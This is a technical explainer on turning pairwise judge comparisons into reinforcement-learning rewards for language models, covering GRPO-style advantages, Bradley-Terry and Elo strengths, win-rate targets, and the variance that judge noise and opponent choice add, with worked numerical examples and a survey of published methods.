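# Training Rewards from Pairwise Matches: Noise, Intransitive Preferences and Exploitability

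## How matches between responses become a training reward

Reinforcement learning from pairwise comparisons is a family of methods that train language models on tasks with no answer key. A model writes several answers to the same request, a judge compares them in pairs and picks the better one in each, and the training algorithm makes the winners more likely and the losers less likely. Developers use it for stories, research reports, travel plans and general conversation. It developed from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that turned raw language models into chat assistants, and since 2025 several large developers have included it in their published training recipes.

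The *policy* is the model being trained. For a prompt x, it assigns every possible text y a probability π(y | x). A *response* is one complete text sampled from that distribution. Two responses to the same prompt usually differ, so trainers sample a *group* of them, often 8 or 16, for each prompt. The *judge* is the person or, in most recent work, the language model that picks the better of two responses. Each such comparison is a *match*, and each response in it is the other's *opponent*.

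A judge does not always give the same verdict on the same pair, so the basic quantity is the *win probability* p(i,j), the chance that the judge prefers response i to response j, with p(i,j) + p(j,i) = 1. A response's *win rate* is the average of its win probabilities, or of its actual results, over a stated set of opponents. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) builds its reward from win rates to train a small model to write fiction. Responses are compared on each criterion in a list, and one that beats five of its seven opponents on a criterion earns 5/7 for that criterion.

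In an example with four imaginary responses, A to D, the *ordered table* gives the better response in each pair a win probability of 0.5 plus 0.1 times the difference in rank.

| | against A | against B | against C | against D | win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | – | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | – | 0.30 |

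### From reward to update

Training aims to raise the expected reward J, which is the sum over all responses y of π(y | x) · R(y). Only the probabilities π depend on the model's parameters, at least if one holds the opponents fixed for the duration of a step, as training code does. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, the gradient of the whole sum is itself an average over sampled responses:

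∇J = E[ R(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Each training step draws a response, obtains its reward, finds the direction in parameter space that would make the response more probable, and moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that a model emits one by one), so in the simplest case every token receives the same multiplier, the reward. This method does not require differentiating the judge, so a verdict of "first" or "second" is enough to train on.

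Win rates are never negative, so with the raw win rate as multiplier, even D, the worst response in the table, has its probability pushed up whenever the policy samples it. Better responses get larger pushes, so the update is correct on average, but any single update depends heavily on which responses were sampled. The solution is to subtract a *baseline* b from the reward. As long as b does not depend on the sampled response, it does not bias the update, because E[b · ∇ log π(y | x)] = b · ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0. The last two steps hold because probabilities sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero.

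A small calculation shows how much subtracting a baseline can help. Suppose a policy writes either A or D, each with probability one half, and its only parameter is the log-odds of writing A. The rewards stay at 0.70 for A and 0.30 for D. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the parameter is +0.5 when the policy draws A and –0.5 when it draws D, so raw rewards give an update of +0.35 after A and –0.15 after D. The average update is +0.10, but half the time the update makes A less likely, even though A has the higher reward. With a baseline of 0.50 subtracted from the rewards, the update is +0.10 after either draw.

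The reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*, the number that multiplies the gradient. Practical systems weight each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clip that ratio to a narrow band around 1 to limit how far one batch of match results can move the policy. Many also add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

### Advantages within a group

Older RLHF systems used an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains a second network to predict the reward and takes that prediction as the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, drops the second network. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward:

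advantage of i = R(i) – mean of R(1), …, R(G)

For the ordered table the advantages are +0.20, +0.07, –0.07 and –0.20.

The group average includes the response's own reward, so it is not the independent baseline that the proof requires. A *leave-one-out* advantage fixes this by averaging only the other G – 1 rewards. It equals the group-mean advantage multiplied by G/(G – 1). With eight responses the factor is 8/7, which a small change in the learning rate would compensate for.

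If every response in a group is matched against every other and the judge allows no ties, each match produces exactly one win, so the group's average win rate is 0.5 regardless of the responses' quality. The group mean is then a constant, and the leave-one-out mean, rather than the group mean, introduces the superfluous factor.

A more important choice is whether to divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Standard GRPO does this, as does *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to write research reports. Motwani and colleagues leave the division out, following a variant named Dr. GRPO. In the ordered table the standard deviation is 0.149, and division turns the advantages into +1.34, +0.45, –0.45 and –1.34. If every gap were ten times smaller, so that A beat B with probability 0.51 instead of 0.6, the plain advantages would also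 be ten times smaller, but the standardised ones would not change.

Whether this helps depends on whether the gaps reflect real differences or noise. Dividing by the standard deviation gives each prompt a similar influence on training, even when its responses differ only slightly, but it also amplifies noise. In *ArenaRL*, a method from Alibaba, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in groups where all the responses are good. The real differences shrink while the judge's errors remain, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns those errors into full-sized updates. They are criticizing rewards from single scores, but the same arithmetic applies to any reward.

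Yang and colleagues ran both algorithms with single scores as rewards, but the results were inconclusive. When the judge scored each criterion separately, GRPO beat Dr. GRPO on a benchmark of research reports (42.8 against 37.0 after one pass through the data, 41.2 against 37.5 after two). When the judge gave one overall score, GRPO led after the first pass but fell to 32.1 after the second, no better than the untrained model, while Dr. GRPO scored 37.4. Dr. GRPO also changes how the update treats long responses, so the division may not be the only cause of these gaps.

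### Bradley-Terry strengths and Elo ratings

A win rate depends on who the opponents were. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952, assigns each response a latent strength s that belongs to the response alone. The log-odds of winning equal the difference in strengths:

p(i,j) = 1 / (1 + exp(–(s(i) – s(j))))

Equal strengths give a win probability of 0.5, a lead of 0.41 gives 0.6, and a lead of 1.39 gives 0.8. Only differences matter, so adding the same amount to every strength leaves the probabilities unchanged. The model also implies that odds multiply along a chain, which can be tested against the ordered table. There, A beats B at odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds, so A should beat C at 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.69. The table has 0.70. For A against D, the model predicts 0.77 and the table has 0.80. The ordered table therefore fits the Bradley-Terry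 model closely, but not exactly.

Other tables do not come close to fitting a single ranking. In the *cyclic table*, A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

| | against A | against B | against C | win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | – | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | – | 0.5 |

No set of strengths can reproduce this cycle, since A would have to be stronger than B, B stronger than C, and C stronger than A. The best Bradley-Terry fit makes all three equal and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each response in every match, although the actual outcomes are nearly certain. The win rates are also equal, and every expected advantage is zero.

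Elo ratings, familiar from chess, are a running version of the same model. After each match, both ratings move in proportion to the surprise:

new rating = old rating + K · (result – expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the step size. The expected result is the Bradley-Terry probability on a different scale, 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400)), so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If two responses are both rated 1000 and K is 32, the winner rises to 1016 and the loser falls to 984. If the winner had been a heavy favourite, the ratings would hardly have changed. The rule is gradient ascent on the Bradley-Terry likelihood, one match at a time, because the derivative of the log-probability of a win with respect to the winner's strength is 1 minus the expected result.

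Against a single opponent, a rating lead and a win rate can each be calculated from the other. Motwani and colleagues fix their untrained model's rating at 1000 on a fiction benchmark and report 1181 for the trained model. That 181-point lead implies a win rate of 73.9%, the same figure they list.

Most RLHF systems use Bradley-Terry to train a *reward model*, a network that reads one prompt and one response and outputs a strength. They fit it so that the differences between outputs match a large set of human verdicts. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores each response by itself, without any matches. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* that this leaves a mismatch between the comparisons people supply and the single score the policy receives.

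### Why trainers compare instead of scoring

For some tasks, a program can check the answer. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, gives mathematics and competition coding as typical examples, and writing a research report as a task that most people regard as uncheckable. Much of the use of language models is of this second kind. Motwani and colleagues cite an estimate that 56.4% of use is open-ended, and they train on short fiction and health questions. Zhang and colleagues work on research reports, open-ended writing, and travel plans that must fit a budget and a timetable.

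The obvious reward for such tasks is a numerical score from a capable judge. Zhang and colleagues found that as the policy improves during training, its responses to a prompt grow more alike and their scores bunch together, for instance between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. They also had the judge score the same responses repeatedly. For the query they show, repeated scores for one response varied about as much as scores for different responses. Much of a ranking based on one round of such scores therefore reflects random variation in the judge's scoring.

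Scores also have to mean the same thing on every prompt. If a judge gives 7 to both a decent poem and a poor itinerary, the size of the reward carries little information for training, and Xu and colleagues blame this lack of calibration for unstable training. In a comparison, the judge sees both texts and only has to say which is better. Xu and colleagues use the probability that a response beats a reference answer to the same prompt as the reward, averaged over both orders of presentation, so a response identical to its reference gets exactly 0.5 on every prompt.

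There is good evidence that models can compare responses usefully, at least for fiction. Motwani and colleagues had a model write N stories for a prompt, judge every pair itself and keep the story with the most wins. They then had a stronger model, GPT-5.2, compare the chosen stories with others by the same model. The chosen stories won more than half the time for every N from 2 up. The margin grew with N and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. So a model can recognise better writing than it typically produces. However, the experiment did not test choosing stories by scoring each one separately, so it does not show how much of the benefit comes from comparing them.

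Yang and colleagues came closer to a fair test by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same prompts with the same judge, and changing only how verdicts became rewards. After one pass through the data, training on win rates from all pairs gave a benchmark score of 46.3, compared with 42.8 for the best method using single scores and 32.1 for the untrained model. After two passes, win rates reached 50.6 and GDPO, a scoring method that normalises each criterion separately before adding them up, reached 50.7. Some of their tournament formats did better than either, at about 55. The same model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was the judge in training and the grader in the evaluation, so part of every gain may reflect a closer fit to that model's preferences. These results suggest that comparisons improve the model faster at first, but that careful use of scores can catch up with plain win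 rates.

Comparing responses in pairs requires many matches, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size. A group of 16 responses already makes 120 pairs. Comparison also discards the absolute level of quality, so the best of eight dreadful travel plans wins its matches just as the best of eight excellent ones does. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that the reward curve cannot be used to tell whether training is working. With all-play-all win rates, the average reward is 0.5 throughout training.

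### From human comparisons to tournament rewards

Yang and colleagues trace preference learning from Christiano and colleagues, who learned reward functions from human comparisons in 2017, through the RLHF work of Stiennon and colleagues (2020) and Ouyang and colleagues (2022). These RLHF systems used the comparisons to train a reward model. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preferred and rejected responses without a reinforcement learning loop. GRPO, introduced in 2024, already generated a group of responses to each prompt, so matches between those responses were the natural next step.

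The first methods, published in 2025, mostly compared responses with a reference. Xu and colleagues at ByteDance published theirs in April. The same month, *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), also from ByteDance, described a judge that compares two responses and whose probability of answering "yes" or "no" becomes the reward. Its developers found that this kind of judge made training more stable, particularly when they mixed open-ended and checkable tasks, and suggested that fewer outlying scores may be the reason. In June, *Writing-Zero* (2025) applied a comparing judge to writing tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues, it sorted responses into better and worse by comparing them with randomly chosen references. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) scored a response –1, 0 or 1 if it was worse than, similar to or better than a reference answer. Pref-GRPO, an image-generation method from the same year, instead compared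 all responses in the group with each other and used their win rates as rewards.

Tournaments followed in 2026. Zhang and colleagues tried five formats in January, from all-play-all to knockout brackets, and Yang and colleagues published their repeated tournaments in May. Others varied the judge or the scoring. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on problems with known answers, then used its comparisons of several responses as rewards for mathematics, physics and open-ended instructions. *UniCreative* (2026) has the judge write criteria for each creative prompt before comparing responses. *RRC* (2026) builds rewards from rankings and tests them on general chat.

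The documentation for several released models describes pairwise judging in training. Besides MiniMax-M1, these models include Kimi K2, which acts as its own critic on open-ended tasks. NVIDIA documents the practice in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a judge that compares responses with a fixed reference.

| Model | Opponents | What becomes the reward |
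|---|---|---|
| *MiniMax-M1* | a reference answer | –1, 0 or 1 |
| Kimi K2 | other responses in the group | a ranking by the model's own critic |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | two neighbours in a ring of 16 | average of the judge's helpfulness scores |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | a fixed reference | the judge's confidence that the response wins |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | all others in the group | helpfulness scores, combined as in Nemotron 3 Nano |

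Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, call pairwise comparison the de facto standard for training on AI feedback, and cite Kimi K2 and Nemotron 3 as evidence. The list above gives this claim some support for the open-ended part of training, although it covers only developers who publish their recipes. Pairwise methods also differ in how they compute the reward. In Nemotron 3 Nano, the judge reads two responses together but scores each one's helpfulness from 1 to 5. A response's reward is its average score over its two matches, and the judge's ranking of the pair is used only to break ties. The policy therefore trains on scores rather than wins, so a response that loses both its matches by 4 to 5 gets a higher reward than one that wins both by 3 to 2.

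## What a win rate measures

Nemotron 3 Nano's training can give a losing response a higher reward than a winning one. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the reward is for. The reward is wrong as an estimate of how often the judge prefers a response, but it may be right as an estimate of how helpful the judge finds the response. An estimate's bias is the gap between its average value and the quantity it is meant to estimate, its *target*, so a reward can only be called biased relative to a specified target.

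### Four targets

The *latent strength* s(i) is the one from the Bradley-Terry model, and it exists only if the judge's preferences fit that model.

The *Borda score* is a response's average win probability over a fixed field of opponents. If μ(j) is opponent j's share of the field,

B(i) = Σ μ(j) · p(i,j)

The Borda score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who championed a voting rule of this kind in the eighteenth century. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the chance that people prefer the response to a randomly drawn candidate. Because the score depends on the pool of candidates, a Borda score against a weak model's answers is a different quantity from one against experts' answers.

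The *on-policy win rate* uses the same formula with the policy's own output as the field:

W(i) = Σ π(j | x) · p(i,j)

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) use an estimate of the win rate W(i) to train agents on control tasks. They reward each attempt with the share of the policy's other attempts that it beats. Those other attempts change whenever the policy does, so W(i) can change even when the response and the judge stay the same.

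*Outside quality* is how good a response is by some standard other than the judge's verdicts, such as whether a travel plan keeps to its budget or how much an answer helps its readers. Matches alone cannot determine it. Suppose ten readers compare two medical answers and nine prefer the first, giving it a win probability of 0.9. If each of the nine gains one point of benefit from it and the tenth loses one, the first answer is better by 0.8 points on average. If the tenth instead follows bad advice and loses 20 points, the first answer is worse by 1.1 points on average, although its win probability is still 0.9.

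Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove a general version of this. With only two annotators who may disagree, no method can always recover their average reward, even from unlimited comparisons. The damage is limited if annotators follow Bradley-Terry with strengths equal to a constant β times a utility between 0 and 1. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the best possible average utility is then at most (β/2 · (1 + e^–β)/(1 – e^–β))² times the Borda winner's. This factor is 1.17 for β = 1 and 25 for β = 10. The guarantee weakens as annotators become more decisive, because someone who nearly always picks the better answer reveals little about how much better it is.

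### The two example tables

In the ordered table, where A is best and D is worst, the first three targets give the same ranking but differ in nearly every other respect.

| | best-fitting strength | Borda score, equal field | W if the policy writes D 97% of the time | W if it writes A 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.65 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| B | +0.21 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| C | –0.21 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
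| D | –0.65 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

The other three responses have 1% each in the last two columns. A's Borda score is 0.65 instead of 0.70 because the field includes A itself, and a match between A and itself counts as even. As training moves the policy from D towards A, A's on-policy win rate falls from 0.79 to 0.51, although A's quality does not change.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to comparisons from a field ranks responses by their Borda scores in that field. At the best fit, the derivative of the likelihood with respect to each strength is zero, which happens only when the model's predicted win rate for each response equals the actual one. Predicted win rates rise with strength, so the fitted strengths and the Borda scores give the same order. The proof holds even if the model describes the judge poorly, but it assumes that every response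 has its own free strength. A reward model instead scores all responses with one shared set of parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe linear reward models that rank a response below one that every annotator likes less.

The cyclic table has no latent strengths. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a simple test for this. If latent strengths exist, their differences cancel around a loop, so the log-odds of winning must add up to zero. For A, B and C, they add up to –0.04 in the ordered table and 6.6 in the cyclic table. The cyclic table still has Borda scores and on-policy win rates. For example, against a policy that writes B 60% of the time and the others 20% each, A has a win rate of 0.66, B 0.50 and C 0.34.

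### Why one match can be unbiased

Take a response i, draw an opponent j from the policy independently of i, and let the judge decide. Let X be 1 if i wins and 0 if it loses. Averaging first over the judge's verdicts and then over the draw of the opponent gives

E[X | i] = Σ π(j | x) · p(i,j) = W(i)

So the result of one match is an unbiased estimate of the on-policy win rate, provided the opponent is drawn at random from the policy and the judge's verdicts follow p(i,j). This holds even if responses have no latent strengths and preferences contain cycles. The other members of a response's group are random draws from the policy, so the result against any one of them is an unbiased estimate, and so is the average over all of them.

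Unbiased does not mean accurate. If the policy writes A to D equally often, A's on-policy win rate is 0.65, while a single match pays it 1 or 0, so the reward is off by at least 0.35 every time. But the update multiplies the reward by a gradient, and errors that average to zero in the reward also average to zero in that product. (Dividing by the group's standard deviation spoils this slightly, because the divisor depends on the same results.)

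The same result is generally a biased estimate of any other target. It does not estimate the win rate against a set of expert answers or strength on the log-odds scale, and it estimates outside quality only to the extent that the judge's preferences match it. A tournament that pairs winners with winners does not choose opponents at random, so its raw win rates need correcting even for the on-policy target.

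### What the update climbs

It would be natural to say that such training maximises the policy's win rate against itself, but there is nothing there to maximise. Write V(π, μ) for the chance that a response from policy π beats one from policy μ:

V(π, μ) = Σ Σ π(i | x) · μ(j | x) · p(i,j)

If μ = π, the sum contains every pair in both orders with equal weight, and p(i,j) + p(j,i) = 1. So V(π, π) is one half for every policy, good or bad, and its gradient is zero.

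Training gets a useful gradient by holding the opponent fixed. It takes μ to be a frozen copy of the current policy and differentiates only with respect to π:

g = E[ W(i) · ∇ log π(i | x) ]

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) marks the frozen copy with a "stop-gradient" operator, which means that it is treated as a constant. Ordinary policy-gradient code does this without the operator, because a match result enters it as a plain number.

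Differentiating the opponent's side too would add the term E[(1 – W(j)) · ∇ log π(j | x)]. The expected gradient of a log-probability is zero, so this term equals –g and cancels g. The added term shifts probability toward responses that lose more often, because a worse opponent also raises the first player's win rate.

A coding mistake can produce the same cancellation. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves this for zero-sum games in which one output supplies both players' moves and GRPO normalises both players' rewards together. Each output earns r in one role and –r in the other, and both numbers multiply the same gradient, so the update is exactly zero on every sample. Matches between two separate responses do not have this problem.

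Those matches can train both participants. Draw i and j independently from the policy, and give each its result minus one half, so that the winner gets +½ and the loser –½. The update is

(X – ½) · (∇ log π(i | x) – ∇ log π(j | x))

The part with i has expectation g, because X averages to W(i) and subtracting a constant doesn't change the expectation. In the part with j, the multiplier is ½ – X, which is j's result minus one half. Since i is a random opponent for j just as j is for i, this part also has expectation g, and the total has expectation 2g.

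The earlier policy, which writes A or D with equal probability, provides a check. Its only parameter is the log-odds of writing A, and A beats D with probability 0.8. The on-policy win rates are 0.65 for A and 0.35 for D, so g = 0.5 · 0.65 · 0.5 – 0.5 · 0.35 · 0.5 = 0.075. In the two-sided version, half of all matches pair identical responses and contribute nothing. The other half contribute +0.5 when A wins and –0.5 when D wins, for an average of 0.3. The expected update over all matches is therefore 0.15, which is twice g.

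*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) uses this estimator and describes it as a leave-one-out advantage in a group of two, where the factor G/(G – 1) is 2. Its direction is no better than that of g, and halving the learning rate would undo the difference in size. But updating on both responses may reduce the variance, as Calandriello and colleagues point out.

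After each step, a new copy of the policy replaces the frozen one, so the policy is always trained to raise its win rate against its most recent version. If a Bradley-Terry model holds, these steps all favour stronger responses. If preferences form a cycle, the steps need not lead to any single best response, so theorists instead look for the minimax winner, a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats more than half the time.

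### The same response in a different field

With one response of each kind, every win rate in the cyclic table is 0.5. Now suppose a group has one A, one C and six copies of B, and that copies of B are evenly matched against each other. A's win rate over its seven opponents rises to 0.79, C's falls to 0.21, and B's stays at 0.50, although only the mix of responses has changed. A Bradley-Terry fit to this group would give A a 91% chance of beating C, but C beats A nine times in ten.

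Whether the new rewards are biased again depends on what they are meant to estimate. If the policy really writes B three-quarters of the time, they are fair estimates of on-policy win rates. They are far off as estimates of Borda scores in a field where A, B and C are equally common.

This kind of reversal can happen without a cycle. Let L beat both M and N 51% of the time, and let M beat N 99% of the time. When all three are equally common, M has a higher win rate than L because it beats N so often. If the policy learns to avoid N, L overtakes M once N makes up less than about 2% of the output. This reversal cannot happen if Bradley-Terry strengths exist, because a stronger response then does better against every possible opponent.

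Language models tend to give the same answer in slightly different words, which produces many near-copies. Procaccia and colleagues tested the effect on a fitted reward model. They had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and also play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model scored romance highest with the original descriptions, but art highest after they added near-copies. Giving less weight to responses with close neighbours kept the scores roughly stable. They designed the example to show the problem, and they caution that ordinary answers to such a prompt may not fall into such distinct clusters. The experiment therefore shows that copies can change a reward, but not how often they do.

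### Whether only the order matters

Arguably, the choice of target doesn't matter as long as all the candidate targets rank the responses the same way. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove something close to this. If Bradley-Terry holds, maximising any increasing function of the win probability, against any distribution of opponents, leads to the same optimal policy. Their experiments also partly support this view, since how well the optimisation went predicted performance better than the choice of objective did.

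In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) score a group of responses with a learned reward model, keep only the ranking, and assign advantages in equal steps from +2 for the best response to –2 for the worst. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to summarise, GOPO reached GRPO's final validation reward by step 100, and a judge preferred that early version to the final GRPO model 52% of the time. Results on chat and with smaller models were similar.

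The theorem, however, concerns where training would end up with perfect optimisation and no penalty for drifting from the reference model. During training, the sizes of the rewards determine which responses become more likely. Suppose four equally likely responses have strengths 6, 1.5, 0 and 0. Strength and on-policy win rate rank them in the same order. If the reward is strength, the group average is 1.875, so the second response has a negative advantage and is discouraged. If the reward is the on-policy win rate, the second response scores 0.54 against an average of 0.5, so its advantage is positive and it is encouraged.

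With a drift penalty, the sizes of the win rates also affect the final policy. In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025), the best policy against a fixed opponent weights each response by its reference probability times exp(win rate / β), where β is here the strength of the penalty. In the ordered table with an equal field and β = 0.1, A's win rate is 0.10 higher than B's, so the penalised optimum favours A over B by an extra factor of 2.7. If a majority vote replaces the judge, the favourite wins every match. The order stays the same, but A's lead grows to 0.25 and the factor to 12.

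Small reward gaps also slow learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal rewards to the responses the policy is likely to write. In their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a less accurate reward model with more spread-out rewards could do better than the true reward.

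Choi and colleagues' results do not contradict this, because equal steps are also a choice of sizes. In the ordered table, they are ten times the plain advantages. In a group with three nearly identical responses and one terrible one, equal steps would create large differences among the three. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) rejects a similar rank transform because it weakens the information in the margins. Equal steps also make updates larger. By Choi and colleagues' formula, the squared noise in the gradient is 1.7 times that of GRPO for groups of eight, so some of the faster learning may come from larger updates. Their evidence is good reason to distrust the margins of learned reward models, but it does not show that margins do not matter.

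Win rates become less sensitive to differences in strength near 0 and 1. Against an equal opponent, one extra unit of strength raises the win probability from 0.50 to 0.73. Against an opponent four units weaker, the same improvement raises it from 0.982 to 0.993, a gain about one-twentieth the size. A policy that is much stronger than a fixed reference opponent therefore gets almost no extra reward for improving further. Using the log-odds of winning as the reward would give both improvements equal weight, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a family of objectives that includes both win probability and log-odds. But a single match cannot give an unbiased estimate of log-odds, because it can only produce one reward for a win and another for a loss, and the average of these is always a linear function of the win probability.

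## How noisy a single match is

One match gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of a response's win rate. The noise has two sources, and asking the judge again removes only one of them.

### Judge noise and opponent luck

A response may meet a strong opponent or a weak one, and the judge may then decide the match either way. For a randomly drawn opponent j, the variance of the result X splits accordingly:

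Var(X) = E[ p(i,j) · (1 – p(i,j)) ] + Var( p(i,j) )

The first term is the *judge noise*. A win-or-loss result with win probability p has variance p(1 – p), and the formula averages this over opponents. The second term is the *opponent luck*, the variance of p across opponents.

| | judge noise | opponent luck | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the ordered table | 0.203 | 0.007 | 0.21 |
| A in the cyclic table | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

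In the ordered table, A wins with probability 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, so the judge noise is the average of 0.24, 0.21 and 0.16. These probabilities are close together, so opponent luck adds little variance. In the cyclic table, the judge almost always gives the same verdict on a given pair, and A's result depends mostly on whether it meets B or C. The total variance is always W(1 – W), where W is the win rate, so it doesn't show how much comes from judge noise and how much from opponent luck.

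If a trainer draws m opponents independently and has the judge decide each pairing r times, the average result has variance

opponent luck / m + judge noise / (m · r)

For a fixed number of verdicts, the first term shrinks as m grows and the second stays the same, so using new opponents is never worse than repeating verdicts on the same one. With four verdicts on A, the choice makes little difference in the ordered table, where the variance is 0.053 with four opponents and 0.058 with one opponent judged four times. In the cyclic table, the variance is 0.063 with four opponents and 0.183 with one. Judging that one pair endlessly would still leave a variance of 0.16, or a standard deviation of 0.40.

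These numbers are large next to the differences that training has to find. A's reward from a single match has a standard deviation of 0.46, while A's win rate is only 0.13 above B's. If A and B each play one match against a random opponent, A gets the higher reward 30% of the time, B does 17% of the time, and otherwise they tie. A round robin among the four responses gives each of them three matches and reduces A's standard deviation to 0.26, still twice the gap in win rates. Reducing it to 0.13, the size of the gap, takes 12 matches.

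Judge noise is different from judge error. A judge that always prefers the worse response is consistent, and its mistakes are part of p. Results from *Writing-Zero*, Alibaba's method for training a writing model with a judge that compares responses, help separate the two. On a creative writing test set, a single verdict from the judge matched the recorded human preference 57.5% of the time, and a majority of eight verdicts matched it 59.2% of the time. If each verdict had the same independent 57.5% chance of matching on every pair, a majority of eight would have matched about 66% of the time. Most of this judge's disagreements with people are therefore consistent, so neither more verdicts nor more opponents will remove them.

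### One opponent for the whole group

Writing-Zero's training algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), needs only about one match per response. The policy writes a group of responses, 16 in the paper's example, and the algorithm picks one at random as a temporary reference. The judge compares each response with the reference, writes a critique and scores both texts from 0 to 10. A response that outscores the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other response gets –1. The algorithm doesn't subtract a mean from these advantages or divide them by a standard deviation. Writing-Zero first considered keeping a good response from an earlier round as the reference, but the policy soon surpassed it.

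Sharing one opponent ties the luck of all the responses together. To see when this helps, split the win probability against a reference k into three parts:

p(i,k) = W(i) + (½ – W(k)) + d(i,k)

The first part is the response's on-policy win rate. The second measures how easy the reference is to beat and is the same for the whole group. The third, d, is any effect specific to the pairing.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show what happens to the shared part in GRPO. They write its gradient, with the leave-one-out baseline and no division by the standard deviation, as an average over all pairs in the group of

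½ · (∇ log π(i | x) – ∇ log π(j | x)) · (R(i) – R(j))

This average is a second-order *U-statistic*, which means it averages one symmetric function over every pair in a sample. It depends only on differences between rewards, so anything that raises or lowers all of a group's rewards by the same amount has no effect on it.

In the ordered table, with all four responses equally likely, d is zero everywhere. For example, A's win rate of 0.65 and B's of 0.55 give p(A,B) = 0.65 + (0.50 – 0.55) = 0.60, which matches the table. With a shared reference, subtracting the group mean therefore removes all the opponent luck, whereas with separate opponents the luck would remain. In the cyclic table every win rate is 0.5, so the differences between entries come entirely from the specific pairings, and subtracting the group mean removes none of the opponent luck. With B as the reference, the expected rewards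 are 0.9 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.1 for C. With C as the reference, they are 0.1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.5 for C, so A goes from the most encouraged response to the most discouraged. The variance that opponent luck adds to the difference between A's and C's rewards is 0.32 with a shared reference and 0.21 with separate opponents.

BRPO doesn't get this cancellation because it doesn't subtract a mean. If the reference is D from the ordered table, the expected advantages of A, B and C are +0.6, +0.4 and +0.2. If the reference is A, the expected advantages of B, C and D are –0.2, –0.4 and –0.6. Training therefore encourages C when D is the reference and discourages it when A is. BRPO limits this effect by discarding groups in which too many responses get advantages of the same sign. At its threshold of 0.6, it drops a group of 16 if 13 or more do.

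A trainer can use every response as an opponent instead of relying on one reference. *ViRA* (2026), a method for visual agents, groups attempts across several versions of an input. It includes a related proof that crediting all combinations of attempts instead of one fixed pairing never increases the variance of the gradient.

### Whether the expected advantage is zero

*Writing-Zero* states that BRPO needs no normalisation because its advantages have an expectation of zero. With one verdict per match and no ties, this is correct on average over groups, because the response and the reference come from the same policy and, before they are sampled, each is equally likely to win. The advantages within a single group need not sum to zero, as the examples with D and A show. Subtracting the group mean makes them sum to exactly zero in every group, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group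 Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) includes the short proof.

The claim fails when the judge votes more than once. BRPO's rule gives +1 only if the response wins "in all voting conditions", and –1 otherwise. With two independent votes, the chance of +1 is p². Since p averages ½ over random pairs, p² averages ¼ + Var(p), and the expected advantage is

2 · (¼ + Var(p)) – 1 = –½ + 2 · Var(p)

This is –0.45 for a policy that writes A to D equally often. It reaches zero only when Var(p) is ¼, which requires every verdict to be certain. Ties have a similar effect even with one vote, because a draw also scores –1.

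A negative average adds variance to the gradient but does not by itself bias it, since adding a constant to every reward has no effect in expectation. It also interferes with the filter. In a group of 16 equally good responses, two votes would produce 13 or more results of –1 about 40% of the time, so the filter would often drop a group with an ordinary reference. With one vote, it would drop only about 2% of such groups.

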